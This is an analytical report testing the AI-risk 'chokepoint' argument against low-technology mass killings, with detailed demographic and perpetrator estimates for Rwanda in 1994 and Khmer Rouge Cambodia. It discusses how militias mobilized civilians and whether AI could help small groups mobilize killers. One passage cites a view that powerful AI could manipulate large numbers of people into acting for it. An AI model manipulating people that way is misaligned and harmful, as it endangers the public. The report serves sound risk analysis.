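# Mass killing by organized people with simple means, and the argument that mass killing needs scarce materials

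## The argument that mass killing must pass through scarce materials

Mass killing is the killing of very many people through the deliberate acts of others. Over the past century, governments and armed movements did much of it with simple means. Death tolls ranged from hundreds of thousands to many millions in Rwanda in 1994, in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge (the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979), and in the famines that governments caused or prolonged in Ukraine and China. The people responsible relied on farm tools, clubs, light arms, forced labour and control over food.

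A separate body of writing, on catastrophic risks from new technology, starts from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Much of it assumes that anyone who wants to kill on a huge scale must first get something rare. A chokepoint is a scarce material, facility or supplier that a harmful project must use and that someone else can control. The chokepoint argument is that all routes to mass casualties pass through a few chokepoints, so defenders have only a short list of routes to guard. AI companies and governments could use such a list to decide what to test for and what to block. Organized killing with machetes or hunger seems to be missing from that list. How much this matters depends on who could kill in these ways and whether AI would make it easier for them.

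### From lethality to a list

Most writers who rely on the argument use a piece of it at a time. Put together, the pieces run:

1. Killing on a large scale needs a source of lethality far beyond the unaided human body: stored energy (as in a bomb), toxicity (as in a nerve agent) or self-replication (as in a contagious germ).
2. Such sources are few.
3. Each depends on a material or facility that someone other than the killer can control.
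4. So defenders can list the routes to mass death and guard them.

Fissile material is the standard example. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) points out that an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. He counts nine states with nuclear weapons and notes that no non-state group is believed to have ever had one. He partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for this limited spread.

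Synthetic DNA is the newer example. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes DNA synthesis (the manufacture of DNA to order) as the natural place for a safeguard because it is the step that turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists screening synthesis orders among the ways to keep material for biological weapons from malicious buyers.

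A material that can be controlled is not always controlled in practice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for AI policy, presents customer screening by DNA suppliers as an existing safeguard. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He adds that no US federal rule required suppliers to screen when he wrote. A defender of the chokepoint argument can fairly answer that DNA supply is a chokepoint that has not been properly guarded, and that it should be.

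The argument appeals to people who work on AI because a physical check could keep working after safeguards on the software fail. *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as long as the dangerous step still requires DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials, governments can police these even where the protections on AI models fail. It concedes that if the path to catastrophe became cheap, local, fast and hard to detect, governments would have nothing left to police except everybody's daily life. The essay considers this very unlikely for near-term biological misuse and plausible in the more distant future.

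Bill Joy raised this worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), when he was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. He granted that nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials and closely held information, but he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." A quarter of a century later, his prediction has come only partly true for biology. Amodei reports that materials have become much easier to get, but that the work still takes an enormous amount of expertise.

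Bostrom makes a similar point by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If a government tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, plenty would remain. He concludes that restricting materials works well against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere.

Joy and Bostrom both imagine an invention that makes the rare ingredient unnecessary, but the killer in their scenarios still has something far deadlier than his own hands. Rwanda and similar cases cast doubt on whether mass killing requires this. A death toll is the number of killers multiplied by the average number of people each of them kills. A lone killer needs a weapon that can kill 100,000 people to cause that many deaths, but 50,000 killers can reach the same toll with ordinary tools if they average two victims each.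 Famine fits the formula less neatly, since a few officials can starve a whole region, but they too depend on many subordinates to seize grain and block movement. So the premise that large-scale killing needs extraordinarily deadly means is safe only when the number of killers is small, and the argument as usually put omits that condition.

There is also some reason to doubt that the sources are few. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares published surveys of extreme AI risk and finds that their coverage and categories seem "fairly subjective". One survey divides the risks into decisive and accumulative ones, another into six types according to who is accountable, and a third, on malicious use, into threats to digital, physical and political security. These surveys classify AI risks, not methods of killing, so the finding is only indirect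 evidence about the list of chokepoints. Still, a list of chokepoints can look complete mainly because everyone who drew it up was thinking about weapons.

### States, small groups and Bostrom's hypothesis

The chokepoint argument has two versions, which writers sometimes conflate. The universal version applies to every actor, including states, while the small-group version applies only to individuals and small groups that do not control a state or an army.

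Writers on AI risk usually need only the small-group version of the argument. They are concerned with uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what an actor can already do, and actors who can do little now have the most to gain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the misuse worry as AI spreading expert knowledge while gene synthesis gets cheaper, so that small groups or even individuals become able to produce devastating biological weapons. A proposal on danger thresholds for AI, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), describes a test involving the same kind of actor. Its example of a very hard evaluation was to have an AI model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

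Amodei gives the fullest account of why small groups are the concern. He argues that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that one person rarely has both, because someone with the training to release a plague usually has a career and a lot to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons but lacked the expertise. Amodei fears that AI will give the ability to people who now have only the motive. He writes that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, its models may already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

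80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* includes a wider range of actors, naming "a country, group, or individual" as possible users of weapons that AI helps to create. Amodei worries about states too, "likely substantially more so", but under the separate heading of seizing power. He separates the two because seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, whereas a weak actor can cause destruction wherever defence is much harder than attack. That reasoning fits an attack with a germ much better than a massacre with hand tools, in which the killers have to overpower their victims and anyone who would protect them.

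Bostrom's paper is the clearest philosophical statement of the concern about small groups. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which he thinks we are in now, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", that technologies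 capable of such devastation are extremely unlikely ever to arrive, and treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

The most relevant part of Bostrom's scheme is the "Type-1" vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who can't be deterred from causing mass destruction, makes devastation extremely likely on its own. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but civilization probably would not last long if they could instead spend that year making a germ that kills billions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

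He adds in a note that these people need not coordinate, since each destroys a city alone. Mass killing with low technology does require coordination. If the same 8,000 people were scattered across the world with machetes, they would commit a horrifying number of murders, but without organization they would almost certainly be stopped long before the total resembled a genocide.

Bostrom defines "technology" broadly enough to include institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies, and he observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's capacity to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He also describes a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it. But he gives the mob only one paragraph, and he groups it with problems like pollution, where a great many people respond to incentives, rather than with the small-group threats.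 Someone who took only the Type-1 scenarios from the paper could easily conclude that the danger always comes from a device.

### What a counterexample has to show

Low-technology mass killing is the killing of very many people with common tools, light arms, forced labour or hunger, without weapons of mass destruction. It depends on mobilization, which means getting large numbers of people to take part in a collective act and directing them in it. Persuasion and coordination are two parts of mobilization that are easy to confuse. Persuasion is using communication to change what a person believes, wants or is willing to do. Coordination is bringing many people's actions together in time, place and purpose, whatever each of them believes. Someone persuaded by a pamphlet may still stay at home, and people ordered to assemble at dawn may come even if they disagree about why they are there. An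 AI system might be good at one of these and of little use for the other.

To refute the chokepoint argument, a case of low-technology killing has to meet three conditions:

- **Scale.** It kills enough people to count as the kind of event the argument is about.
- **No controlled material.** It needs nothing scarce that an outsider could have withheld and thereby stopped the killing.
- **Availability.** The actor the argument is about could have done it.

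This report uses 100,000 deaths from a single directed campaign, however long it lasts, as a convenient working line for mass killing. That is far above the toll of any massacre by a lone gunman and within the range of what people fear from one nuclear weapon on a city. It is also far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a comparable economic collapse, so a case can pass 100,000 deaths without bearing on his hypothesis. Raising the line to a million deaths would exclude Rwanda on most estimates but keep Cambodia and the great famines.

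The historical cases therefore easily meet the test of scale, and they meet the test of materials nearly as easily. Machetes, hoes and clubs were household goods in farming countries, and no inspector could have removed them. Firearms complicate this slightly, since organizers often had them and governments do regulate them, but a state that is itself doing the killing already has guns. Famine is a stranger case because food is a material, and the perpetrators controlled the supply themselves and killed by restricting access to it, which is the usual way to prevent a material's misuse.

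The two versions of the argument differ on availability. The universal version covers states, and states did these things, so the availability condition adds nothing. The small-group version covers people without a state or an army, but every one of the historical cases had a government, a ruling party or an army behind it. The cases show what rulers can do with subjects, but leave open whether a small group could assemble a comparable following. AI might change the answer to that question.

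*Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), a page from AI Impacts, argues that large projects have until now needed the labour of many people. This has handicapped projects that most people would refuse to join or would fight to stop, such as genocide. If AI can do the labour, such a project could go ahead with the cooperation of very few. The page also lists the objection that this argument identifies an effect without indicating how strong it is.

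Much of the labour in a massacre is physical, so someone who replaces human killers with machines needs factories, parts and computer chips, all of which depend on materials that others can control. The gap in the chokepoint list is AI that gets *people* to act. Little has been written about this, and opinions differ. A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum essay describes catastrophic persuasion as doubtful without a godlike AI, partly because the idea is hard to turn into a coherent threat model. Amodei, also in a footnote, thinks powerful AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people into doing what the systems want in the physical world, "or simply pay" them.

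## Rwanda, 1994: mass killing with machetes and clubs

Between April and July 1994, Rwanda's government tried to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. In about 100 days, its soldiers, its militias and many civilians killed more than half a million people, apparently most of them without firearms. The genocide is unusually well documented. Rogall (2015), in *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, knows of no other conflict with separate village-level data on violence by armed groups and by civilians. Researchers can use these data to estimate how many people took part and why.

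### How the killing spread

Tutsi made up roughly a tenth of Rwanda's population and Hutu nearly all the rest. The two groups spoke the same language, and many had intermarried. Belgium, which took over the country after the First World War, hardened the distinction by registering every citizen's ethnicity and reserving administrative posts and higher education for Tutsi. Hutu politicians took power at independence in 1962, and the violence of that period drove several hundred thousand Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. The civil war pushed President Juvénal Habyarimana to form a multi-party government and agree to share power, but the tension persisted.

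In the same years two Hutu parties built up militias, the Interahamwe and the Impuzamugambi. They recruited mostly unemployed young men in the big cities, and the army and the Presidential Guard trained them. In January 1994 an informant told Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, that 1,700 men had trained in military camps outside the capital, Kigali, and were spread through the city in groups of 40. The informant had orders to register every Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes.

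On 6 April 1994 attackers whose identity is still in dispute shot down the president's plane. Within hours, extremists in the Hutu parties had taken over key positions in the government. That night the Presidential Guard went around Kigali killing moderate politicians, journalists and civil rights activists. The prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and the ten Belgian soldiers guarding her were among the first to die. The new interim government declared a nationwide curfew, and its soldiers and militiamen set up roadblocks to check identity cards, which gave the holder's ethnicity.

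Scholars whose work is reviewed in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) showed that political elites had planned the killing and that the state had carried it out. Some earlier commentary had blamed ancient hatred or the collapse of the Rwandan state. The state was very well suited to carrying out the killing. It had 11 prefectures, which contained 145 communes, about 1,510 sectors and about 6,300 cellules. The 1991 census counted 7.1 million Rwandans, so an average cellule had some 1,100 people. *How Many Died in Rwanda?* (Verpoorten, 2020) explains that below the cellule, every ten houses had a local leader who knew everyone in them. These leaders reported births, deaths and moves up the chain, and the local records gave each person's ethnicity.

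Local officials enforced the curfew and began organizing the killings in their communities, while soldiers and militiamen drove out from the cities to advance the campaign. New instructions from the centre could take effect quickly. Late in the genocide, attacks on women rose in many places at about the same time, which the historian Alison Des Forges took as a sign of a national decision. Straus found that when the violence began and who was in control varied considerably between regions, but once it took hold in a community, civilians came to join it in much the same way across the country.

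The killers attacked Tutsi who had gathered in churches, schools and government buildings, where most of the large massacres happened. They also killed people at roadblocks and while searching from house to house and through fields, woods and marshes. They killed Hutu too, for belonging to the political opposition or for refusing to take part. The RPF had meanwhile gone back to war, and the genocide ended when the RPF defeated the government's forces in July.

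### The death toll

Researchers mostly estimate the toll by subtracting the number of Tutsi who survived from the number who would have been alive in Rwanda at the end of July 1994 without the genocide. Verpoorten begins with the simplest version. The census of August 1991 recorded 597,459 Tutsi, or 8.4 per cent of the population. With growth of 2.5 per cent a year, there would have been about 643,000 by the end of July 1994. Head counts in refugee camps found 105,000 survivors, and other estimates add 25,000 who stayed out of the camps and 20,000 in Zaire and Tanzania. Subtracting these 150,000 survivors gives an estimate of 493,000 dead.

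Verpoorten thinks the census figure is too low. Critics accuse the Habyarimana regime of under-reporting Tutsi to keep their quotas for school places and public jobs small, and some Tutsi registered as Hutu to escape discrimination. Deceiving the local administration was harder, because everybody there knew everybody else. Verpoorten obtained the local administration's population figures for 1987, which put the Tutsi share at 10.63 per cent. The gap between these figures and the census was 5 per cent in Butare province and 56 per cent in Byumba. She treats 10.63 per cent as a minimum, because nobody had a reason to over-report Tutsi. Applied to the 1991 population, that share gives 754,713 Tutsi in that year and about 812,000 by July 1994.

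Verpoorten assumes that the Tutsi population grew by 2.5 per cent a year. The local records imply a rate of 2.7 per cent in the 1980s, which Verpoorten lowers to allow for the civil war. Earlier studies had used rates from 1.8 to 3.2 per cent.

The number of survivors is harder to pin down. Later surveys found between 202,000 and 309,000, but by then a fund was supporting survivors, so people had a reason to identify themselves as such, and some of those in the surveys may have returned from abroad. Local studies of the three provinces with the highest Tutsi shares put survival at about 25 per cent or less, although in Gitarama more than half survived. Verpoorten settles on a range of 150,000 to 250,000 survivors, which gives:

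- 812,000 − 250,000 = 562,000 dead
- 812,000 − 150,000 = 662,000 dead

That is roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the Tutsi in the country. The correction to the census, which adds about 169,000 deaths, affects the total more than the dispute over survivors, which changes it by at most 100,000.

Other figures for the death toll range from about 200,000, used in a 2014 BBC documentary, to the Rwandan government's 1,070,014. The low figure comes from the bottom of a range of 206,000 to 376,000 on Genodynamics, a research website. The high figure comes from an official count of victims made in 2000. It exceeds Verpoorten's estimate of the whole Tutsi population, so it can't be a count of Tutsi killed in those 100 days unless Rwanda had far more Tutsi than even the local records show. Many writers, including Rogall, use 800,000.

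Researchers also disagree about who the victims were, as McDoom points out in *Contested Counting*. Verpoorten gives what she calls a "guestimate" of 542,000 Hutu deaths during the 1990s, and shows that plausible assumptions could put the figure anywhere from 212,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates include people the RPF killed, refugees who died of disease and victims of the later fighting in Congo. Nobody has reliably separated out the Hutu whom the organizers of the genocide killed.

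None of this affects whether Rwanda counts as mass killing. The lowest figure in circulation is twice the working line of 100,000 deaths.

### Machetes, clubs and guns

There is essentially only one set of figures for the weapons used. Straus cites a government study that attributed 37.9 per cent of the deaths to machetes, 16.8 per cent to clubs and 14.8 per cent to firearms, but he warns that its accuracy cannot be verified. Other official figures give grounds for caution. The government's main report lists 154 communes where the genocide took place, nine more than Rwanda had, and its statistics cover October 1990 to the end of 1994, a much longer period than the genocide.

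If the shares are roughly right, machetes and clubs account for a little over half of the deaths (54.7 per cent). The other means Straus lists include grenades, swords, knives, drowning, arson, sticks, rocks and bare hands.

The share for firearms probably understates how much guns mattered. In the large massacres at churches and schools, the attackers often included soldiers or militiamen with firearms, and Straus observes that a single man with several grenades or an AK-47 could easily kill ten or more people in one attack. Guns also make it much harder for a crowd to fight back or escape, even when the attackers then kill with machetes. Most of the victims seem to have died by simple means, but the killers often had men with guns beside them.

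### Who did the killing

Earlier estimates of the number of perpetrators ranged from 25,000 to three million. The top figure, which some Rwandan officials have given, exceeds the entire Hutu population aged 18 to 54 at the 1991 census (about 2.6 million). Straus tried to produce a better estimate by asking the killers. He counts as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack on a civilian in order to kill or seriously injure, including members of the group who did not strike a blow. He counts looters only if they also joined such an attack.

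In 2002 he interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, choosing them at random where he could. All had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, so they had less to gain from lying than people still awaiting trial. He asked each how many people had been in the attack and how many cellules they came from. He reasoned that prisoners might well lie about their motives or how many people they had killed, but had little reason to lie about the group's size as long as he didn't ask for names. Only one of the 210 said he had attacked alone. The average group had 116 people, with an average of 22 from each cellule.

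Straus then scaled this up to the country:

| Step | Calculation | Perpetrators |
|---|---|---|
| One attacking group in each cellule where genocide occurred | 133 communes × 44 cellules × 22 people | 128,744 |
| Groups changed over the weeks, so 30 to 35 people per cellule | 5,852 cellules × 30 to 35 people | 175,560–204,820 |
| Soldiers and militiamen from outside the community | add 10,000 | 185,560–214,820 |
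| Fewer attacks in 11 communes with few Tutsi or an early RPF takeover | 15 to 20 people per cellule there | 178,300–207,560 |

He rounds the result to between 175,000 and 210,000 people, or 7 to 8 per cent of the adult Hutu population and 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men.

The least certain step is the increase from 22 people per cellule to 30 or 35. Straus says he knows of no systematic way to calculate it and gives his best estimate from fieldwork, yet it accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total. The average of 22 also hides large regional differences, from 10 in Gikongoro to 38 in Butare, although he had few interviews in each. As a rough check, he took the 110,000 people in prison on genocide charges, subtracted 19 per cent, the acquittal rate, and assumed that about as many other perpetrators were dead, abroad or at large, which gives around 178,000. The agreement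 between the two methods is reassuring, but the second also depends on a guess about how many perpetrators were not in prison.

The courts later handled far more cases than this. According to Human Rights Watch, the new government had to decide in August 1994 how many of the hundreds of thousands of participants to prosecute, while its minister of justice was working from a hotel room. Ordinary courts had judged only 7,211 people by June 2002. Rwanda turned to gacaca, a traditional form of community justice, and set up almost 10,000 local courts. Rogall counts about 77,000 cases in their most serious category, which covers planners, leaders, notorious murderers, rapists and torturers, and another 430,000 in the category for other killers, attackers and accomplices. The total of 507,000 is well over twice Straus's estimate.

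Part of the gap arises because these are counts of cases, not people. Someone who killed in several places could face a case in each, which Rogall thinks is especially likely for militiamen who moved around. The second category also covers accomplices to serious attacks who did not intend to kill. Some of the accused were also innocent, and there are allegations that people occasionally used the courts to settle old scores.

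Convictions match Straus's estimate much more closely. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (2023) uses gacaca records to estimate that the courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of a violent offence. That is only about a tenth above the top of Straus's range, which he began estimating from 210 interviews. The same study finds that another 618,000 to 654,000 people were guilty only of property crimes, for a total of 847,000 to 888,000 participants. *Genocide, Justice, and Rwanda's Gacaca Courts* (Brehm, Uggen and Gasanabo, 2014) put participation at more than a million. Much of the difference between "200,000 perpetrators" and "a million participants" therefore depends on whether looters are counted.

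Dividing Verpoorten's death toll by Straus's number of perpetrators gives about three or four victims for each. But hardly anyone was average. The prisoners in Straus's sample admitted to killing 0.7 people each, and he uses this figure for an illustration:

- Suppose there were 200,000 perpetrators and 500,000 victims.
- 180,000 of the perpetrators were ordinary civilians who killed 0.7 people each. They account for 126,000 deaths, about 25 per cent.
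- The other 20,000 were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous killers. They account for the remaining 374,000 deaths, about 75 per cent, or nearly 19 people each.

On these assumptions, 10 per cent of the perpetrators did 75 per cent of the killing. Straus doubts the exact numbers but thinks the idea behind them is probably right. The main weakness is the 0.7, since prisoners have good reason to admit to less than they did. If they had killed twice as many people as they said, ordinary civilians would account for half of the deaths and the hard core of 20,000 for the other half. With a higher toll of 662,000 and the same 0.7, the hard core's share rises to about 81 per cent.

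It might seem to follow that the civilians hardly mattered, but I don't think the figures support that.

The figure of 0.7 includes only the people a man admitted to personally killing. Civilians also searched the fields, surrounded houses and stood guard while others killed. Local people knew who the Tutsi were and where they might hide.

### Rain, roads and the militias

The hard core may also have mattered by recruiting others. Villages with more militiamen had more civilian killers, but that correlation is hard to interpret. Militiamen may have gone where a zealous local leader was already raising a mob, in which case the correlation would overstate their influence. Or the organizers may have sent them where civilians were holding back, in which case it would understate their influence.

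Rogall uses the weather to get around this problem. The militias drove along the few good roads and then turned onto dirt tracks, where heavy rain slowed them down. A village some way from the main road therefore tended to get fewer militiamen if it rained on its track during the genocide, and that rain had nothing to do with how willing the villagers were to kill. Rogall measures how hard a village was to reach by multiplying the logarithm of its distance from the main road by the logarithm of the rainfall along the way. He controls for distance alone, for rain in the village itself and for the usual rainfall on the track at that time of year, so that only the unusual weather of 1994 is left to explain the differences. The data cover 1,433 sectors, which he calls villages, with about 4,900 inhabitants each.

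He uses gacaca prosecutions as a stand-in for participation, with the most serious category representing armed groups and the second civilians. In a village at an average distance from the main road, one standard deviation more rain on the track meant 16 fewer militiamen, about 30 per cent of the mean, and fewer civilian killers too. From these two effects, he finds that 1 per cent more militiamen led to 1.3 per cent more civilian perpetrators, about twice the effect that the plain correlation suggests. There were about 5.6 civilian cases for every armed-group case, so this equals 7.3 more civilian perpetrators for each additional militiaman.

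The method fails if rain on the tracks affected civilian killing in some other way, for example by keeping civilian killers at home. Rogall argues that they mostly killed close to home anyway, because there was a curfew and fewer than 1 per cent of Rwandans owned a car or truck. He also repeats the analysis using only rain from the first five days, when the curfew was strict, and gets almost the same effect (1.33), though with a much wider margin of error.

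Rogall puts the number of soldiers and militiamen who came from outside the villages at about 50,000. If each of them brought in 7.3 civilians, together they brought in 365,000, or 85 per cent of the 430,000 civilian cases. Adding the 50,000 themselves gives 415,000, or about 82 per cent of all cases. This is close to Rogall's own figure of 83 per cent of the deaths, which assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the number of perpetrators. The 83 per cent includes deaths at the hands of civilians whom the militias brought in, whereas Straus's 75 per cent covers only the people the hard core killed directly.

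The arithmetic is correct, but 365,000 is too high to be a believable number of people. It is far more than the roughly 230,000 individuals whom the courts convicted of violence, and more than Straus's total estimate. Rogall counts court cases, which outnumber people. Multiplying by 50,000 also assumes that the effect per militiaman stays the same all the way down to zero outside militiamen, a situation the data don't cover. The direction and rough size of the effect seem much more reliable than the total.

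The published version again reports 7.3 more civilian perpetrators for each member of an armed group (Rogall 2021, *Data and Code*). *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, attributes over 80 per cent of Tutsi deaths to the 50,000 men, who were about 10 per cent of the perpetrators.

A small number of militiamen brought many civilians into the killing. Rogall had no direct evidence on whether they forced civilians to kill or led them into it, so he worked out what each possibility would imply and compared this with the pattern across villages. In most places, the pattern fits militiamen who gave orders, set an example and taught people what to do. But in villages with many marriages between Hutu and Tutsi, about 9 per cent of the sample, the militias seem to have needed force. The 2021 version describes the mechanism as civilians'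 obedience. The American Economic Association's summary adds that villagers would probably have overwhelmed the militias if they had resisted.

The 2015 version also finds that militiamen had to be present in a village to mobilize its civilians. Radio propaganda could not replace them, although *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) attributes about a tenth of the violence to the extremist station RTLM.

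### Saturday meetings

The militias called on a habit of obedience that had developed before 1994. From 1974 the Rwandan state required citizens to do community work on Saturdays, under a programme called Umuganda. People dug ditches to control erosion and built roads under the supervision of local leaders, and before or after the work they attended meetings that promoted the ruling party. In the early 1990s the meetings became more openly political.

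In *Preparing for Genocide*, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2015), including Rogall, asked whether these Saturdays had made people readier to kill. No records exist of how many meetings took place or who attended, so the study again relies on rain, since heavy rain would have spoiled or cancelled outdoor work. The researchers counted the Saturdays with more than 10 millimetres of rain in each sector between October 1990 and March 1994, and compared the count with later prosecutions of civilians. An increase of one standard deviation, or about four rainy Saturdays, was associated with a 16 per cent lower rate of civilian participation in the genocide. The published article (Bonnier and colleagues, 2020) gives 17 per cent.

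In results that Bonnier and colleagues (2016) presented as slides, each additional rainy Saturday lowered the participation rate by 0.32 percentage points from an average of 7.7 per cent, while the estimates for the other six days were all close to zero. If rain had affected participation through harvests or incomes, a rainy Tuesday should have mattered about as much as a rainy Saturday.

The effect came entirely from areas run by pro-Hutu parties. In areas run by opposition parties, it seems to have reversed. More rained-off Saturdays went with more violence there, which would mean that the meetings had helped to calm hatred. The researchers call this evidence of a reversal only suggestive. They also decline to estimate how many people would have killed if there had been no meetings, since every sector had at least some dry Saturdays.

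Local leaders used these meetings to spread propaganda, but the meetings also got people used to turning out together when an official called. The study finds evidence that the programme did more than spread propaganda, though its data don't show how much of the effect came from persuasion and how much from coordination.

### What was scarce

The tools were not scarce. Guns probably mattered a good deal at the large massacre sites, but the army and the militias already had them by April 1994.

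Information about the victims was plentiful too, because the state had recorded everyone's ethnicity and neighbours could supply the rest. People who would join in were also plentiful, up to a point. By Straus's estimate, more than four in five adult men did not take part in an attack, but the organizers did not need them to.

The organizers had a limited number of men who would go to a village and start the killing. The 50,000 outside soldiers and militiamen averaged about eight or nine for each cellule where genocide occurred. They had to travel, and the rainfall evidence suggests that fewer civilians joined the killing where the men could not easily get through. The organizers were also short of time, because the RPF was advancing and the government feared a foreign intervention.

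Muddy tracks could slow the killing, but they were not a chokepoint in the argument's sense, because the government that wanted the killing also controlled the roads, the vehicles and the men. Rwanda is therefore a strong counterexample to the universal version of the argument, but a much weaker one to the small-group version. The 1,700 men in Kigali in January 1994, who had trained in military camps, were perhaps the closest to a small group in this history. On the informant's account, they could have carried out a massacre in the capital. But there would have been only one of them for every three or four of the 5,852 cellules where genocide occurred. If hardliners had not seized the state, the men would also have had no curfew to keep people in place and no local officials to call out the neighbours.

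## Killing through forced labour and hunger: Cambodia, Ukraine and China

The governments in this section killed many of their victims by controlling where people lived, how hard they worked and how much food they kept. Nobody had to reach and strike each of these victims, as the killers in Rwanda did. The Khmer Rouge combined hunger with mass execution, while in Soviet Ukraine and Maoist China almost all the victims died of hunger. Even low estimates put each death toll at more than ten times the working threshold of 100,000 deaths.

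### Cambodia, 1975–79

The Khmer Rouge, formally the Communist Party of Kampuchea under Pol Pot, fought a civil war against the American-backed government of Lon Nol. By early 1973 they held about 85 per cent of Cambodia's territory, according to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Khmer Rouge History*. They took the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 and immediately began to empty it.

About two million refugees from the fighting had crowded into the city. In *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, the demographer Patrick Heuveline describes how the new rulers forced the urban population onto the roads immediately and without explanation. Food was running short, but he agrees with the historian David Chandler that the motive was probably political. On the road, people began to suffer the exhaustion and hunger that would last for the next four years. The evacuation also made them dependent,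 because they arrived in villages where they had no land or stores of their own. The regime called these former townspeople "new people", as opposed to the "base people" who already lived in the countryside.

The regime put both groups to work in cooperatives and on construction sites. The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), the UN-backed court that tried the surviving leaders, examined several of these places in detail. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018) describes the Trapeang Thma dam, where labourers worked long hours in all weathers without rest days. Unit chiefs checked how much each person produced and punished those who missed their quota. Workers faced threats including smaller rations and death if they failed to carry out an assignment. A worker weakened by hunger was more likely to miss the quota, so a cut in rations could lead to further punishment.

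During 1976 and 1977 the cooperatives also took over cooking. Families had to eat in communal dining halls, and officials in many places punished people for foraging or keeping food at home. Whoever ran the kitchen now decided how much each person ate. Heuveline notes that rations depended on a person's perceived value to society, so soldiers had priority and productive adults ate better than children.

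By 1976 food was scarce for all civilians, partly because the regime supplied its troops first and exported some of the rice crop to pay for arms. The party's plan called for three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the usual pre-war yield, and local officials who missed this target had good reason to send the state its share anyway. Clinics had lost their trained staff and medicines, so malaria and other diseases killed people who might otherwise have recovered.

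The regime held this system together through fear, using nearly 200 security prisons. The ECCC found that large numbers of people disappeared in Tram Kak district and that their relatives had no lawful way to learn what had happened. Near another dam, guards used a Buddhist pagoda as a prison and killing site for workers. The regime sent more than 12,000 people to their deaths from its best-known prison, S-21 in Phnom Penh, but they made up only about 1 per cent of the victims of its violent killings. Most executions happened in little-known local places.

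The risk of death varied a lot between groups. Stephen Heder's interviews in 1980 and 1981 suggested that about 25 per cent of the Khmer base people died, 33 per cent of the Khmer new people and 50 per cent of the ethnic Chinese new people. His sample was not random, but *The long-term legacy of the Khmer Rouge period in Cambodia*, which uses a 2000 survey that asked people about their siblings, also finds that people from urban or educated backgrounds were more likely to die. Adult men were the most likely to die.

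#### How many died

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so demographers have to reconstruct the toll. The principle is simple accounting:

excess deaths = population at the start − population at the end + births − expected deaths + immigrants − emigrants

"Expected deaths" are those that would have happened if mortality had stayed on its earlier course. Nobody knows this number or any of the other terms exactly. Earlier researchers picked a best value for each term and calculated a single estimate, and their estimates ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, instead gave each of 47 uncertain quantities a range of plausible values. He ran 100 simulations forward from the 1962 census to April 1975 and another 100 backward from the 1998 census to January 1979. He paired each forward run with each backward run to get 10,000 possible histories.

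Cambodia had about 8.1 million people when the Khmer Rouge took power, and 1.9 million people died who would otherwise have lived (95 per cent interval: 1.2 to 2.8 million). That is 21 per cent of everyone at risk, including children born under the regime. Life expectancy at birth fell to about 8 years for males and 17 for females.

The usual range of "one to two million" has only a 60 per cent chance of containing the true death toll, whereas the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.25 million has a 69 per cent chance. The highest estimate, 3.3 million, came from the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge, which added up survivors' reports without correcting for victims reported by several relatives. Heuveline puts the chance of a toll above three million at about 0.5 per cent.

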